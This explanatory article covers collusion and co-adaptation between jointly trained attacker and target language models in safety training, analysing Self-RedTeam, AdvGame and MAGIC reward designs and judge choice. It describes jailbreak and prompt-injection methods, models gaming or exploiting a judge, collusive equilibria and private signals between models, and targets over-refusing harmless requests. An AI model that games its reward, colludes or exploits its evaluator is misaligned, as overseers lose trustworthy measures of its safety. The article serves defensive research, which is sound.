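# Collusion and co-adaptation between jointly trained attacker and target models

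## What joint training is and how it degenerates

Joint training of an attacker and a target is a method for making an AI system harder to misuse. One model, the attacker, learns to write inputs that make a second model, the target, fail, while the target learns to stop failing on them. In the safety training of language models (programs that answer text with text), a failure is usually a harmful answer, such as giving instructions for making a poison to someone who presented the question as a scene from a novel. A judge, which may be a third model, a simple program or a person, decides whether the target failed, and this decision determines the rewards for both models.

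Joint training is meant to produce a target that holds up against people who had no part in the training, but the rewards measure only how each model does against the other. The pair can therefore reach a state in which both models earn good rewards and nothing pushes either one to change, even though an outsider could still break the target with a new attack. A stable outcome that satisfies the rewards but fails the designer's aim is called a degenerate equilibrium.

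### Why train both at once

Testing against a fixed list of attacks takes less compute than joint training, but the list becomes less useful as the target improves. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis met this problem in 1990, when he was evolving sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. His program kept the best networks of each generation and varied them at random. When he tested the networks on randomly generated lists, the search stalled, because after a few generations most networks sorted most of the lists and the test no longer separated good networks from mediocre ones. Hillis then let the lists evolve too, favouring those that the networks failed to sort. The search reached a network of 61 comparisons for sixteen numbers, one more than the best design then known. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge (2021), in *Substitution of the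 Fittest*, credit this experiment with starting the wide interest in competitive coevolution, the evolutionary precursor of joint training.

Freezing the target and training only the attacker has the opposite defect, because the attacker overfits to one opponent's weaknesses and its skill is of little use once someone patches them. A frozen opponent is also rarely at a useful level of difficulty. Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, tested this with small neural networks that learned backgammon by hill-climbing. Their program added random noise to a copy of the current champion's weights, had the champion and the copy play, and shifted the champion slightly towards the copy if the copy did better. In some runs, both played against a fixed opponent. Learning against a weak opponent was fast and then tapered off, while learning against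 a strong one was very slow until the learner's chance of winning rose. In other runs, the copy played against the champion itself, which kept the chance of winning near one half. These runs outperformed all the fixed-opponent runs when tested against an outside program called Pubeval. Each curve averages only four runs, but it is plain enough why an evenly matched opponent helps, and generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a detector of fakes, rely on the same mechanism.

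### One round of training

For language models, a round usually goes like this:

1. The training program draws a seed request, a bare statement of something the target ought to refuse. Many set-ups mix in harmless seeds, so that the target does not learn to refuse everything.
2. The attacker rewrites the seed as an attack, for instance by wrapping it in a story or splitting it into innocent-looking parts.
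3. The target receives the attack and writes a response.
4. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict, which the program converts into two numbers, one reward for each player.
5. The program updates the attacker on its reward and the target on its own.

An update changes the model's policy, which is the probability of each possible output for a given input. Reinforcement learning methods change the policy by trial and reward. The model makes several attempts, and the update raises the probability of those that earned more reward and lowers the probability of those that earned less. The attack success rate, the number people watch most, is the share of attempts that the judge counts as having made the target fail.

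Neither update contains a term for robustness in general. Each model is part of the other's environment.

Designers can update the attacker and target together or in turns. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes alternating updates for populations of simulated network attacks and defences. A new generation of attacks competes against the current defences, the best attack replaces the worst if it improves on it, and then the defences take their turn against the new attacks. One model can also play both roles, which is called self-play, as in the language-model method Self-RedTeam. Designs also differ in how many opponents each player meets. If each of N attacks meets one defence, the computation grows in proportion to N; if every attack meets every defence, it grows with N squared. O'Reilly and colleagues note that the option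 requiring less computation gives a more biased estimate of a player's quality. Training a single attacker model against a single target model is at the low-computation end of this range.

### When both players can gain

Whether the attacker and target can both gain depends on their rewards. In a zero-sum game they can't, because one player's gain always equals the other's loss. In the example below, the attacker can try hard or go easy, and the target can defend broadly or only against a few familiar tricks. Each cell gives the attacker's reward first and the target's second, using invented numbers.

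| | Target defends broadly | Target defends narrowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker tries hard** | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Attacker goes easy** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The attacker's and target's rewards sum to zero in every cell, so any change of cell that raises one reward lowers the other by the same amount. No joint change can leave both better off, even if they arrange it in advance. The same is true if they choose at random among their options, because their average rewards also sum to zero.

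The top-left cell is the outcome the designer hoped for, and it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own strategy. The attacker's payoff would drop from 1 to 0 if it went easy, and the target's would drop from −1 to −2 if it narrowed its defence.

Now suppose the designer adds a bonus of 3 for both players whenever a natural-sounding request gets a full and harmless answer. This is sensible, because without such a bonus the target can win by refusing everything. But suppose also that only an easy attacker paired with a narrow, free-answering target collects the bonus, so the bottom-right cell becomes 3, 3. The top-left cell is still an equilibrium, but the bottom-right is now one too, and both players do better there than in the top-left, where the attacker gets 1 and the target gets −1. Training that reaches the bottom-right cell will stay there,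 with a target that nobody has seriously attacked.

Collusion is a joint pattern of behaviour that earns both players reward but defeats the purpose of the training. It can arise without intent or communication between the models. Co-adaptation is a looser kind of failure, in which each player adapts to the particular partner it trained with and does worse against others. Zero-sum rewards do not prevent co-adaptation, because a target can become excellent at resisting one attacker's habits and still do worse against other attackers.

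Strict opposition can also hinder learning. Pollack and Blair described learning as an exchange between a teacher that asks questions and a student that answers them. If the teacher's rewards follow the student's too closely, the questions tend to be too easy. If the two are opposed, the questions may be too hard to learn from. They proposed letting learners of similar ability teach each other, but warned that this too could get stuck in "antagonistic or collusive dynamics".

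### Collusion in games that are already zero-sum

Pollack and Blair's warning applies even to zero-sum games such as backgammon and chess, because training adds a second game, which they called the meta-game of learning, with payoffs that come from the learning process. In their hill-climbing set-up, a champion is altered only when it loses, so any habit that protects it from correction tends to survive, whether or not it is good play. In chess, a champion can protect itself by steering for a draw or by always playing one style of game, which shrinks the area in which a challenger can find a weakness. Where the rules exclude draws, two players can take turns losing by blundering early. Pollack and Blair argued that these patterns are Nash equilibria of the meta-game and called them mediocre stable states. A single learner that teaches itself can also fall into one, and in that sense collude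 with itself.

Blair and Pollack describe the feedback loop behind this in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* Let X be some region of the game, such as the positions that follow one opening. A player that specialises in X benefits from steering play there, and when play always goes there, it benefits from specialising. A competing learner can break this loop by also getting good at X, which removes the first player's advantage there. But if both players influence where play goes, a longer loop appears. A specialises in X and steers play there, which leads B to do the same, and B's steering then rewards A for having specialised. Which of the two effects is stronger depends on the task.

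This analysis is mildly encouraging when applied to an attacker and a target. The attacker alone chooses the topic, at least when the exchange is a single message and a single reply. If it keeps to one topic, the target learns to handle that topic and the attacker's reward falls, which should push the attacker to switch. The pair will stay on one topic only if something else rewards the attacker for staying, such as the bonus in the example above.

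Pollack and Blair offered collusion as the reason why self-play had failed in many other games, but did not observe it in their own backgammon networks. They argued that backgammon prevents collusion because the rules exclude draws, the dice lead to positions that neither side chose, and a lead is easy to lose, so a player that tries to throw a game may still win it. When their 100,000th-generation network played against itself, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15 and 85 per cent while the opposing pieces could still hit each other. The network, whose 3,980 weights all started at zero, won about 40 per cent of its games against Pubeval. Gerald Tesauro, whose self-taught backgammon program of 1992 they were trying to explain, disputed how much this proved. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he ran his old networks against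 Pubeval and found Pollack and Blair's network substantially weaker. His reply weakens their claim that the learning algorithm hardly mattered, but it does not address their account of collusion, which fits the known failures well but was not directly tested by their experiment.

### The pathologies of competitive coevolution

Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack used the term "mediocre stable states" in the title of another paper in 1998. According to *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025), they identified the difficulty of avoiding both the collapse of one side and a stable equilibrium where both sides stop innovating. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) uses the term a little differently, to mean a cycle in which the populations adopt the same few solutions over and over, giving an impression of competition while nothing improves. In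 2001, Richard Watson and Pollack used a game simple enough to show separately each way that coevolution goes wrong, and their categories are still used.

**Disengagement** occurs when one side gets so far ahead that the contest carries no information. In Watson and Pollack's game, each player is a number and the larger number wins. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge reran a version with two populations of 25 players. Each player was a string of 100 bits, initially all zeros, and its number was the count of ones. When random mutation wrote ones and zeros equally often, competition drove both populations to the full 100, where mutation alone would have left them near 50. They then biased mutation so that it wrote a one three times in four in the first population and one time in four in the second. The populations kept pace for a while and then separated. Once every player on one side beats every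 player on the other, all the winners have the same win record and so do all the losers, so selection can't distinguish between players within either population, and both populations drift.

Pollack and Blair ran into a similar problem in practice. They tried to repeat their backgammon run ten times, using a fixed schedule to raise the number of games a challenger had to win, and only one of the ten players was competitive. Closer examination suggested that in the other nine runs they had raised the threshold too early, before challengers were succeeding often enough, which lowered the success rate further. When they raised it only after challengers were succeeding more than 15 per cent of the time, all ten runs produced competitive players. Reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because an attacker whose every attempt earns zero has no better attempt to learn from.

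*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) shows that **cycling** needs only four strategies. In a language-model version of its example, the attacker might use role-play against a target that has learned to resist only encoded text. The target learns to resist role-play but loses its resistance to encodings. The attacker switches to encodings, the target switches back, and role-play works again. Each step is an improvement against the current opponent, but after four steps both players are where they began. Simione and Nolfi call such loops the most common outcome of competitive coevolution experiments. Zero-sum games can also cycle, although Pollack and Blair had suggested that cycles of this kind are specific to games that are not zero-sum. Convergence in zero-sum games depends on the learning rule as well as the rewards. In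 rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players who each keep switching to the best answer to the other's last move will cycle forever.

Forgetting helps keep the loop going. The ability to beat an old opponent evolves away once that opponent is gone, so some methods keep a hall of fame of past opponents to test against. Even a pair that finds a Nash equilibrium may lose it. Benford and Lehre (2025) derive the conditions under which a coevolutionary algorithm reliably keeps an equilibrium after finding it.

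**Overspecialisation** means that a player learns to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest. It goes with a narrowing of behaviour known in generative modelling as mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few of the many kinds of output it should cover. Gomes and colleagues measured this narrowing in simulations of a predator robot and a prey robot in a small square arena. With ordinary selection on captures and escapes, 23 of 30 runs settled on one type of predator, which drives forward at full speed until it detects the prey and then chases it. Predators that wait by a wall, or turn on the spot until the prey comes close, scored about as well, but only one of the 30 runs explored them.

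Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge report that cycling is more likely when strategies beat each other in a circle, overspecialisation when there are several objectives, and disengagement when the task is easier for one side. Safety training of language models probably has all three features, because fixing one vulnerability can weaken the defence against another attack, there are many kinds of harm to cover, and the attacker has the easier task, since it needs only one vulnerability while the target has to fix them all.

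The pathologies are hard to notice because the scores are relative. A rising attack success rate can mean a better attacker or a worse target. Flat scores on both sides can mean that neither model is changing, or that both are improving at the same speed. Simione and Nolfi distinguish local progress, against the current opponent, from historical progress, against earlier opponents, and global progress, against opponents the player has never met. Training rewards measure only local progress. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, point out that coevolutionary tasks in general need not supply any external measure of performance. The lecture slides *Coevolutionary Statics* attribute collusion and mediocre stable states themselves to this lack of objective information.

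Jointly trained language models can fail in a way that was hardly possible for sorting networks or simulated robots. Because the language models exchange text, they can develop signals that only they can interpret.

| Failure | What happens | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion | The attacker goes easy and both players collect reward | Both scores are high and the target is weak against outsiders |
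| Mode collapse of the attacker | The attacker settles on one weakness | One attack returns again and again with small changes |
| Cycling and forgetting | Each player keeps undoing its own earlier learning | Scores rise and fall in turn, and old attacks start to work again |
| Disengagement | One player gets too far ahead for the other to learn | One score sits at its maximum and the other at its minimum |
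| Co-adaptation | Each player fits its own partner | Performance drops as soon as either one meets a new opponent |
| Private code | The pair develops signals of its own | Messages that only the pair understands |

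## Setting rewards for the attacker and the target

The obvious way to prevent the collusion in the payoff table above is to make the attacker's reward the exact negative of the target's, which makes training a zero-sum game. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took this approach with Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, and proved that the target is safe at equilibrium. But Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argued that a zero-sum game makes the attacker's task too easy, and gave the two models in their method, AdvGame, rewards that are not exact negatives of each other.

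### Self-RedTeam's game and theorem

In the idealised version of Self-RedTeam, the attacker writes a prompt x, the target writes a response y, and the judge gives the pair a score r(x, y) between −1 and 1. An unsafe response scores −1. A safe response scores zero or more, and more if it is also useful. Call the attacker's policy A, the target's policy T and their average score V(A, T). The target tries to raise V and the attacker tries to lower it, which gives the objective

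min over A of max over T of V(A, T).

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of this game the target's response to every prompt is safe, even for prompts that the attacker never sends. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero, and it works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt x₀ still gets an unsafe response, which scores −1.
2. The attacker could send x₀ every time and bring the average down to −1. It has no better option than its equilibrium policy, so the equilibrium average must already be −1.
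3. The target could refuse everything, which would bring the average up to zero.
4. The target would therefore gain by switching, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The assumption about refusals is mild. Judges that grade helpfulness as well as harm tend to rate a refusal as safe but low-quality. The argument would still hold if refusals scored slightly above zero, but it would fail if a designer punished refusals as severely as unsafe responses to avoid training an unhelpful model.

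### A bound on the average

The proof assumes the target gives one fixed response to each prompt, but language models normally sample their responses. For a target that samples, the proof shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least zero.

Suppose a target is asked which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and a safety warning scores +1 while a recipe for toxic gas scores −1. If the target gives the warning 60 per cent of the time and the recipe 40 per cent, its average score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which satisfies the bound.

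This target can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker sends only requests that have no useful safe answer, and the target refuses them all, so its average reward is zero. Switching to the question about cleaners would raise that average to 0.2, which is worse for the attacker. The attacker therefore never asks it, and the target gains nothing by improving its answer. The bound does rule out unsafe responses to requests where refusal is the best safe option, because even a small share of them would bring the average below zero.

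*MAGIC* (Wen, He et al., 2026) closes this gap in theory by using a stricter equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the target's policy must be the best possible for each prompt separately, including prompts the attacker never sends. The paper proves that every response the target might give then scores at least zero, as long as each prompt has a safe fallback. If the target assigned any probability to a response that scores below zero, it could raise its average on that prompt by moving that probability to the fallback. The 60/40 target doesn't meet this condition, because it would average 1 by always giving the warning.

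But the stricter condition is harder to reach by training. In MAGIC, as in Self-RedTeam, the target learns from the prompts it receives, so nothing corrects its responses to prompts the attacker has not found. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by updating the two models in turns. Both theorems also define "safe" by the judge's score, so an unsafe response counts as safe if the judge scores it that way.

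### Targets that refuse everything

A target can satisfy the safety theorem and still be useless. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2026) shows that Self-RedTeam's idealised game has equilibria at both extremes of usefulness.

At one extreme, the target refuses every prompt. Suppose the attacker sends only malicious requests, for which no response scores above zero. The target then can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't push a refusing target's score below zero, so neither can gain by changing. This depends on the attacker continuing to send malicious requests. La Malfa and colleagues assume that the attacker stays close to a reference policy that sends such requests. If two attacker policies are a distance d apart, where d is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, the target's average score differs by at most 2d. The target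 could still gain a little by answering within this bound, so they also require that it can't.

At the other extreme is a target called an oracle, which gives the best safe response to every prompt, refusing malicious requests and helping with everything else. The attacker's best policy against an oracle is again to send only malicious requests. In both equilibria, training therefore goes the same way: the attacker sends a malicious request, the target refuses, and the score is zero. The oracle and the useless target differ only on prompts the attacker never sends, so the rewards do not favor the oracle.

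Self-RedTeam's actual training set-up deals with this by ensuring that the target receives harmless prompts. Half of its seeds are harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as a request for a program that reads public government files, where the harmful version would delete them. The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. The target gains a harm reward for a harmless response and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also gains a refusal reward for refusing a prompt labelled harmful or answering one labelled harmless, and loses that amount if it does the opposite. The attacker gets the negative of both rewards, so it can also gain reward by getting the target to refuse a harmless request. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds, and the target receives the rest unchanged.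 A quarter of the target's prompts are therefore unaltered harmless requests, so it always loses some reward if it refuses everything.

This works against total refusal, though how often models still refuse harmless questions depends on the model and on who does the testing. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, Liu and colleagues found that training raised compliance for four of their five models. La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam versions of three Qwen2.5 models and found that compliance fell by 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points. Neither result is close to total refusal. By contrast, Liu and colleagues report that LLM-LAT, a defence that doesn't use this game, cut compliance on the same questions from 92.4 per cent to 0.4 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

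Llama 3.1 is also the model on which Self-RedTeam looks weakest. Paulus and colleagues trained it with the published Self-RedTeam code and measured its compliance on harmless prompts written to resemble attacks, from the WildJailbreak collection. Compliance fell from 98.8 to 72.8 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' test on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, it fell only to 93.6 per cent, but it was 52.8 per cent for a version trained without private reasoning before each response. Both versions had the same refusal reward, so that reward can't be the only thing that keeps a target from refusing too much.

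### Adding up the two players' rewards

Self-RedTeam pays some further bonuses that are not part of the zero-sum game. Each model gains a format bonus if it separates its private reasoning from its public answer, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. The attacker also gains a faithfulness bonus when the judge gives its rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or harmless, as the seed, and loses that amount when the labels differ. The harm and refusal rewards cancel when the two players' totals are added, which leaves

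attacker's total + target's total = attacker's format bonus + target's format bonus + faithfulness bonus.

The table shows this calculation with every reward and bonus set to 1 and both models following the format. These values are illustrative, not the ones Liu and colleagues used.

| Prompt | Target's response | Attacker | Target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful seed, prompt labelled harmful | Refuses | 0 | 3 | 3 |
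| Harmful seed, prompt labelled harmful | Gives a harmful answer | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Harmful seed, disguised so well that the judge labels the prompt harmless | Gives a harmful answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful seed, disguised so well that the judge labels the prompt harmless | Gives a safe answer | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless seed, prompt labelled harmless | Helps | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Harmless seed, prompt labelled harmless | Refuses | 2 | 1 | 3 |

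Collusion is possible here because the sum of the rewards can rise from 1 to 3, so a change in behaviour can raise both players' rewards. If the sum were 3 in every row, it would still be positive, but the players would be as strictly opposed as in a zero-sum game.

Suppose the attacker disguises harmful requests so well that the judge considers the prompts harmless, and half of these attacks get a harmful answer. The attacker then averages −1 and the target averages 2. If the attacker instead sends blunt requests that the target refuses, the attacker gets 0 and the target gets 3. Both rewards rise by 1, but the target no longer trains on the disguised attacks, which succeeded half the time. Without the faithfulness bonus, the attacker would earn more by keeping the disguise.

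The attacker could get around this by starting from a harmless seed and adding a disguised harmful request. When this worked, it would earn a reward of 2, because the judge compares only the labels and both would be "harmless".

It is unclear whether this happens in real training. La Malfa and colleagues describe Self-RedTeam's attacks as typically short, direct restatements of the harmful request, as the calculation predicts. But they attribute this to the attacker and target sharing one set of weights, and no experiment separates the two explanations. Some evidence also suggests that the bonus is too weak to restrain the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a frozen target, its faithfulness dropped to about 60 per cent, so it often gave up the bonus in order to win.

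In an appendix, Liu and colleagues discuss the mismatch between their theorem and their rewards. They write that the theorem concerns only the harm and refusal rewards, and that it describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. They propose interpreting the bonuses as constraints. Both models must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the target must not refuse harmless requests. Within these limits the game is still zero-sum, and they argue that the theorem applies unchanged. Because nobody can enforce hard limits on a neural network, the training uses penalties with a weight λ instead. As λ grows, the solution approaches that of the constrained game.

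This reading is reasonable, but it weakens the guarantee, which now covers only attackers that satisfy the constraints. The proof also needs a repair, because its fallback is a target that refuses everything, which the constraints forbid. A target that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones could replace it. A more practical problem is that raising λ also strengthens the faithfulness bonus. In the example above, any faithfulness bonus greater than 1 gives the attacker more reward for a blunt request that fails than for a disguised one that succeeds. The attacker therefore stops searching for the best-disguised attacks in the same limit of large λ that the theorem needs.

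Removing the faithfulness bonus creates a different problem, because the attacker can gain reward by turning a harmful seed into a harmless question. In MAGIC, the attacker's reward is the negative of the target's plus a format bonus, and the target's refusal reward depends on the seed, not the rewritten prompt. If the target answers the harmless question helpfully, it loses the refusal reward because the seed was harmful. With every value set to 1, the attacker gets 1 this way, compared with −1 for a faithful attack that the target refuses. The lost reward also trains the target not to answer harmless questions.

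### AdvGame's swapped rewards

Paulus and colleagues object to making the rewards zero-sum. They want the target to comply with harmless requests and to deflect harmful ones by steering the user towards safe, related information instead of just refusing. For harmful requests, they instruct the judge to score both direct answers and unreadable text 0 to 2 out of 10, plain refusals 3 to 5, and excellent deflections 8 to 10. If the attacker's reward were the negative of this score, the attacker would get as much reward for making the target write gibberish as for getting a harmful answer. Gibberish is probably easier to get, so the attacker would learn to confuse the target, and the target would get little practice resisting persuasion.

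AdvGame avoids this by swapping the criteria. When the seed is harmful, the judge assesses the target on deflection and the attacker on how fully the response complies. When the seed is harmless, the target is judged on compliance and the attacker on deflection. The attacker now wins only if it makes the target mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse. Gibberish is bad for both players, so the game is no longer zero-sum, but their shared interest is in readable text, which the designer also wants.

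The swap could also give the two models a less desirable shared interest, in vague half-answers. Under its instructions, the judge gives a response 6 or 7 out of 10 for deflection if it leaks minor operational details while staying informative. If the same response also scored fairly well on compliance, both models could settle on answers like it. This is harder to calculate for AdvGame than for Self-RedTeam because AdvGame's main versions judge responses in pairs, and Paulus and colleagues don't report it happening.

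How far the gibberish objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how its classifier labels gibberish. The figures here assume that the label is "harmless, not a refusal" and that each reward is 1, and they exclude the bonuses. When the target answers a harmful prompt with gibberish, the attacker gets 0, compared with −2 for a refusal and 2 for a harmful answer. On a harmless prompt, however, the target gets its full reward of 2 for gibberish, because the labels don't measure quality.

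Self-RedTeam needed training examples from outside the attacker-target game to keep its responses useful. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows ordinary instructions, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 36.9 before training and 21.0 after self-play alone. With ordinary question-and-answer examples mixed in, it scored 38.1. A target trained on fixed attacks also dropped, to 22.5, so the damage seems to come from rewards that ignore quality rather than from the attacker. La Malfa and colleagues saw some runs collapse into strings of exclamation marks under Self-RedTeam's rewards, but they had changed the training to use small add-on modules and attribute the collapses to instability in those modules.

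### Why AdvGame's equilibrium is unique

AdvGame's objectives also include a KL penalty for each player, a charge that grows as a model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before training. Write T₀ for the target's reference model, R for its reward and β for the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt x, the best policy for the target is

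T*(y | x) = T₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response starts from its reference probability, and training scales it up or down according to its reward.

This formula holds in the tabular case, where the probability of each response to each prompt can be set independently. The average reward is then linear in these probabilities, so on its own it can have many maximisers. For example, if two refusals earn the same top reward, any split of probability between them is equally good. Subtracting the KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave, so it has only one maximiser. If the reference model uses one of the refusals four times as often as the other, the optimal policy does too.

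The target's best response to each prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt, so the target has a single optimal policy. Optimizing the attacker against that policy is a problem of the same form and also has a single solution. Together, these two policies form the unique Nash equilibrium.

In principle, the KL penalty also deals with the problem of prompts that the attacker never sends, because it keeps the attacker from giving zero probability to any prompt that its reference model might write. The target's response to each of these prompts therefore affects its reward. If the attacker keeps sending harmless prompts, a useless target and an oracle can't both be equilibrium outcomes.

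Uniqueness does not guarantee safety, however. The formula gives some probability to every response the reference model could produce. With AdvGame's β of 0.1, lowering a response's reward by 1 divides its odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That may be enough in practice, but it is weaker than the guarantee Wen and colleagues prove for their game, in which the target gives unsafe responses zero probability.

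Real language models also differ from tables in that one set of weights produces all of a model's responses. An update that improves one answer therefore changes others, and the objective can have many peaks as a function of the weights. Even where the equilibrium is unique, the updates may circle it without reaching it, as in the earlier rock-paper-scissors example. Training also samples only a few of the possible prompts. AdvGame runs for at most 1,000 steps, with 32 seeds per step and two attacks per seed. That is at most 64,000 attacks, so a prompt with a one-in-a-billion probability will almost certainly never appear.

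Paulus and colleagues point out a further gap themselves. The target's equilibrium policy depends on the original seed and on whether it was harmful, but the real target sees only the attacker's prompt. The question about household cleaners could come from a seed about making toxic gas or from one about keeping a kitchen safe. The ideal target would deflect in the first case and help in the second, while the real target has to give both users the same answer or guess. Its best policy depends on how often the attacker uses the question for each purpose, so the step in the proof that treats the target's problem as independent of the attacker no longer works.

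### Which design to prefer

AdvGame's results are better than Self-RedTeam's, but they are weak evidence about the effect of the rewards. On adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Paulus and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 31.6 per cent for the original 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 16.8 per cent for the Self-RedTeam version and 4.7 per cent for AdvGame. Besides swapping the rewards, AdvGame used separate models for the two roles, a judge that compares pairs of responses, and a running average of past weights to generate its training text. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score responses one at a time, AdvGame's rate rose to 14.1 per cent. When they removed the running average, it rose to 19.9 per cent, which is worse than Self-RedTeam's rate even though the rewards were still swapped.

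The closest comparison is the AdvGame-GRPO version, which uses single scores as Self-RedTeam does but keeps the swap and the separate models. On HarmBench it scored 14.9 per cent, hardly better than Self-RedTeam. The difference was larger on harmful WildJailbreak prompts, where it scored 22.3 per cent and Self-RedTeam scored 41.1. None of the ablations changes the attacker's reward alone, so even this improvement could come from separating the models.

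The swap doesn't prevent excessive refusal either. When Paulus and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 with AdvGame-GRPO, attacks on HarmBench succeeded only 1.7 per cent of the time, but the model complied with just 45.6 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. In the same tests, the main version of AdvGame complied with 69.9 per cent and Self-RedTeam with 72.8 per cent. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the Llama attacker was too weak to write difficult harmless prompts, which would have given the target too little practice on them.

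OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes rewards that are closer to AdvGame's than to strict opposition. The attacker learns prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the target reads while working, such as emails or web pages. It earns reward for causing a valid failure, as defined for each scenario, while the targets earn reward for resisting the attack and completing their original task. A target that stops working loses its task reward, but this does not earn the attacker a reward. Each scenario also contains legitimate work, which serves the same purpose as Self-RedTeam's harmless seeds.

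On the arguments alone, AdvGame rewards the attacker in a better way than Self-RedTeam. The zero-sum theorem is useful for identifying which assumptions safety depends on, but Self-RedTeam's bonuses take it outside the theorem's conditions, and a zero-sum game can reward the attacker for failures that nobody cares about. It is safer to define the failure that matters and reward the attacker only for that. AdvGame also handles faithfulness better. Its judge compares each attack with its seed, so a well-disguised attack that keeps the original meaning can still count as faithful, and an unfaithful attack can never win a comparison against a faithful one, however well it works. Self-RedTeam's use of harmless prompts that the attacker can't alter is worth keeping, particularly when the attacker is weak.

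## Choosing a judge that neither model can exploit

The attacker's and the target's rewards both depend on the judge's verdicts, so either model can increase its reward by doing what the designer wanted or by producing text that the judge gets wrong. The two models correct each other's weaknesses to some extent, because each loses reward when the other exploits one. But nothing corrects a fixed judge, so if it mistakes some kind of harmful answer for a safe one, the target can keep getting rewarded for that kind of answer until training ends.

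A low error rate does little to prevent the models from exploiting a judge. AdvGame samples up to 64,000 attacks with two responses to each, so a judge that erred once in a thousand responses could make 128 errors. Scattered errors mostly average out, but training amplifies errors that follow a pattern, such as passing any harmful answer that opens with a warning, because each update makes the rewarded pattern more common in the next batch. Training a second model also exposes the judge to more varied text, since unusual attacks draw unusual responses from the target, and a judge is probably least reliable on text unlike anything its makers tested it on.

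In a zero-sum game, a single judging error can benefit only one player. The warning trick benefits the target, so the attacker is rewarded for finding prompts on which the trick fails. But the attacker can benefit from the opposite error by finding harmless questions whose correct answers the judge calls harmful, which trains the target to refuse them. When the rewards are not zero-sum, one error can benefit both players. For example, AdvGame's judge might overrate vague half-answers for both compliance and deflection. AdvGame also uses a single language model for all its judging, with different instructions for each task, so wording that fools the judge in one task may well fool it in another.

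Limiting what the judge reads helps protect it from exploitation. When AdvGame's judge compares responses, it sees the original seed and the responses but not the attack, so the attacker can't sway the comparison with text addressed to the judge. Only the separate check on whether the attack is faithful to its seed uses the attacker's text.

### Scoring responses singly or in pairs

Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are bad at giving absolute safety scores, because there is no ground truth to calibrate the scores against and the same number can mean different things in different contexts. They expect a model to be better at saying which of two responses is preferable, so AdvGame's judge compares two responses to the same attack. In the published instructions, the judge still scores each response out of 10, but training uses only which response won. To train the attacker, the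 judge compares two attacks by the responses they drew.

To connect these preferences to rewards, the main version of AdvGame assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that response y beats response y′ is

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y) − R(y′)))).

Only the difference between the rewards R matters. A response whose reward is 2 points higher wins 88 per cent of the time, whether the rewards are 3 and 1 or 9 and 7, so leniency that raises both rewards equally has no effect. Comparison also gives the attacker something to learn from when both of its attacks fail. The drawback is that when both responses are harmful, training still favours the less harmful one.

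To test the value of comparing responses directly, Paulus and colleagues had the judge score each response in a separate call and counted the higher-scoring one as the winner. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. DAN is a collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell a model to act as a character without rules, and Arena-Hard measures general helpfulness.

| Test | Judged in pairs | Judged singly |
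|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attack success | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| WildJailbreak, attack success | 8.5% | 30.8% |
| DAN, attack success | 10.3% | 20.7% |
| Arena-Hard, higher is better | 61.3 | 56.3 |

Single scoring was worse on every row, yet its training curves showed higher validation rewards for both the attacker and the target. The curves were misleading because a different judge produced the rewards in each run. Rewards also rose when Paulus and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. They interpret the increase as a possible sign that the models were exploiting the weaker judge.

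The outside tests show that comparison worked better in this set-up, but not why. Paulus and colleagues think separate scores are easier to exploit. Those scores could also be noisier, which would weaken training without any exploitation. A second judge could help distinguish these explanations by rescoring responses saved at different points in training. If the models were exploiting the first judge, its scores would rise while the second judge's stalled or fell.

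The advantage of pairwise judging also depends on the learning algorithm. In AdvGame-GRPO, judging in pairs improved safety but made the target noticeably less useful, so Paulus and colleagues used single scores for their main results with that version. They don't claim that pairwise judging is always better.

### Blocking known loopholes with fixed rules

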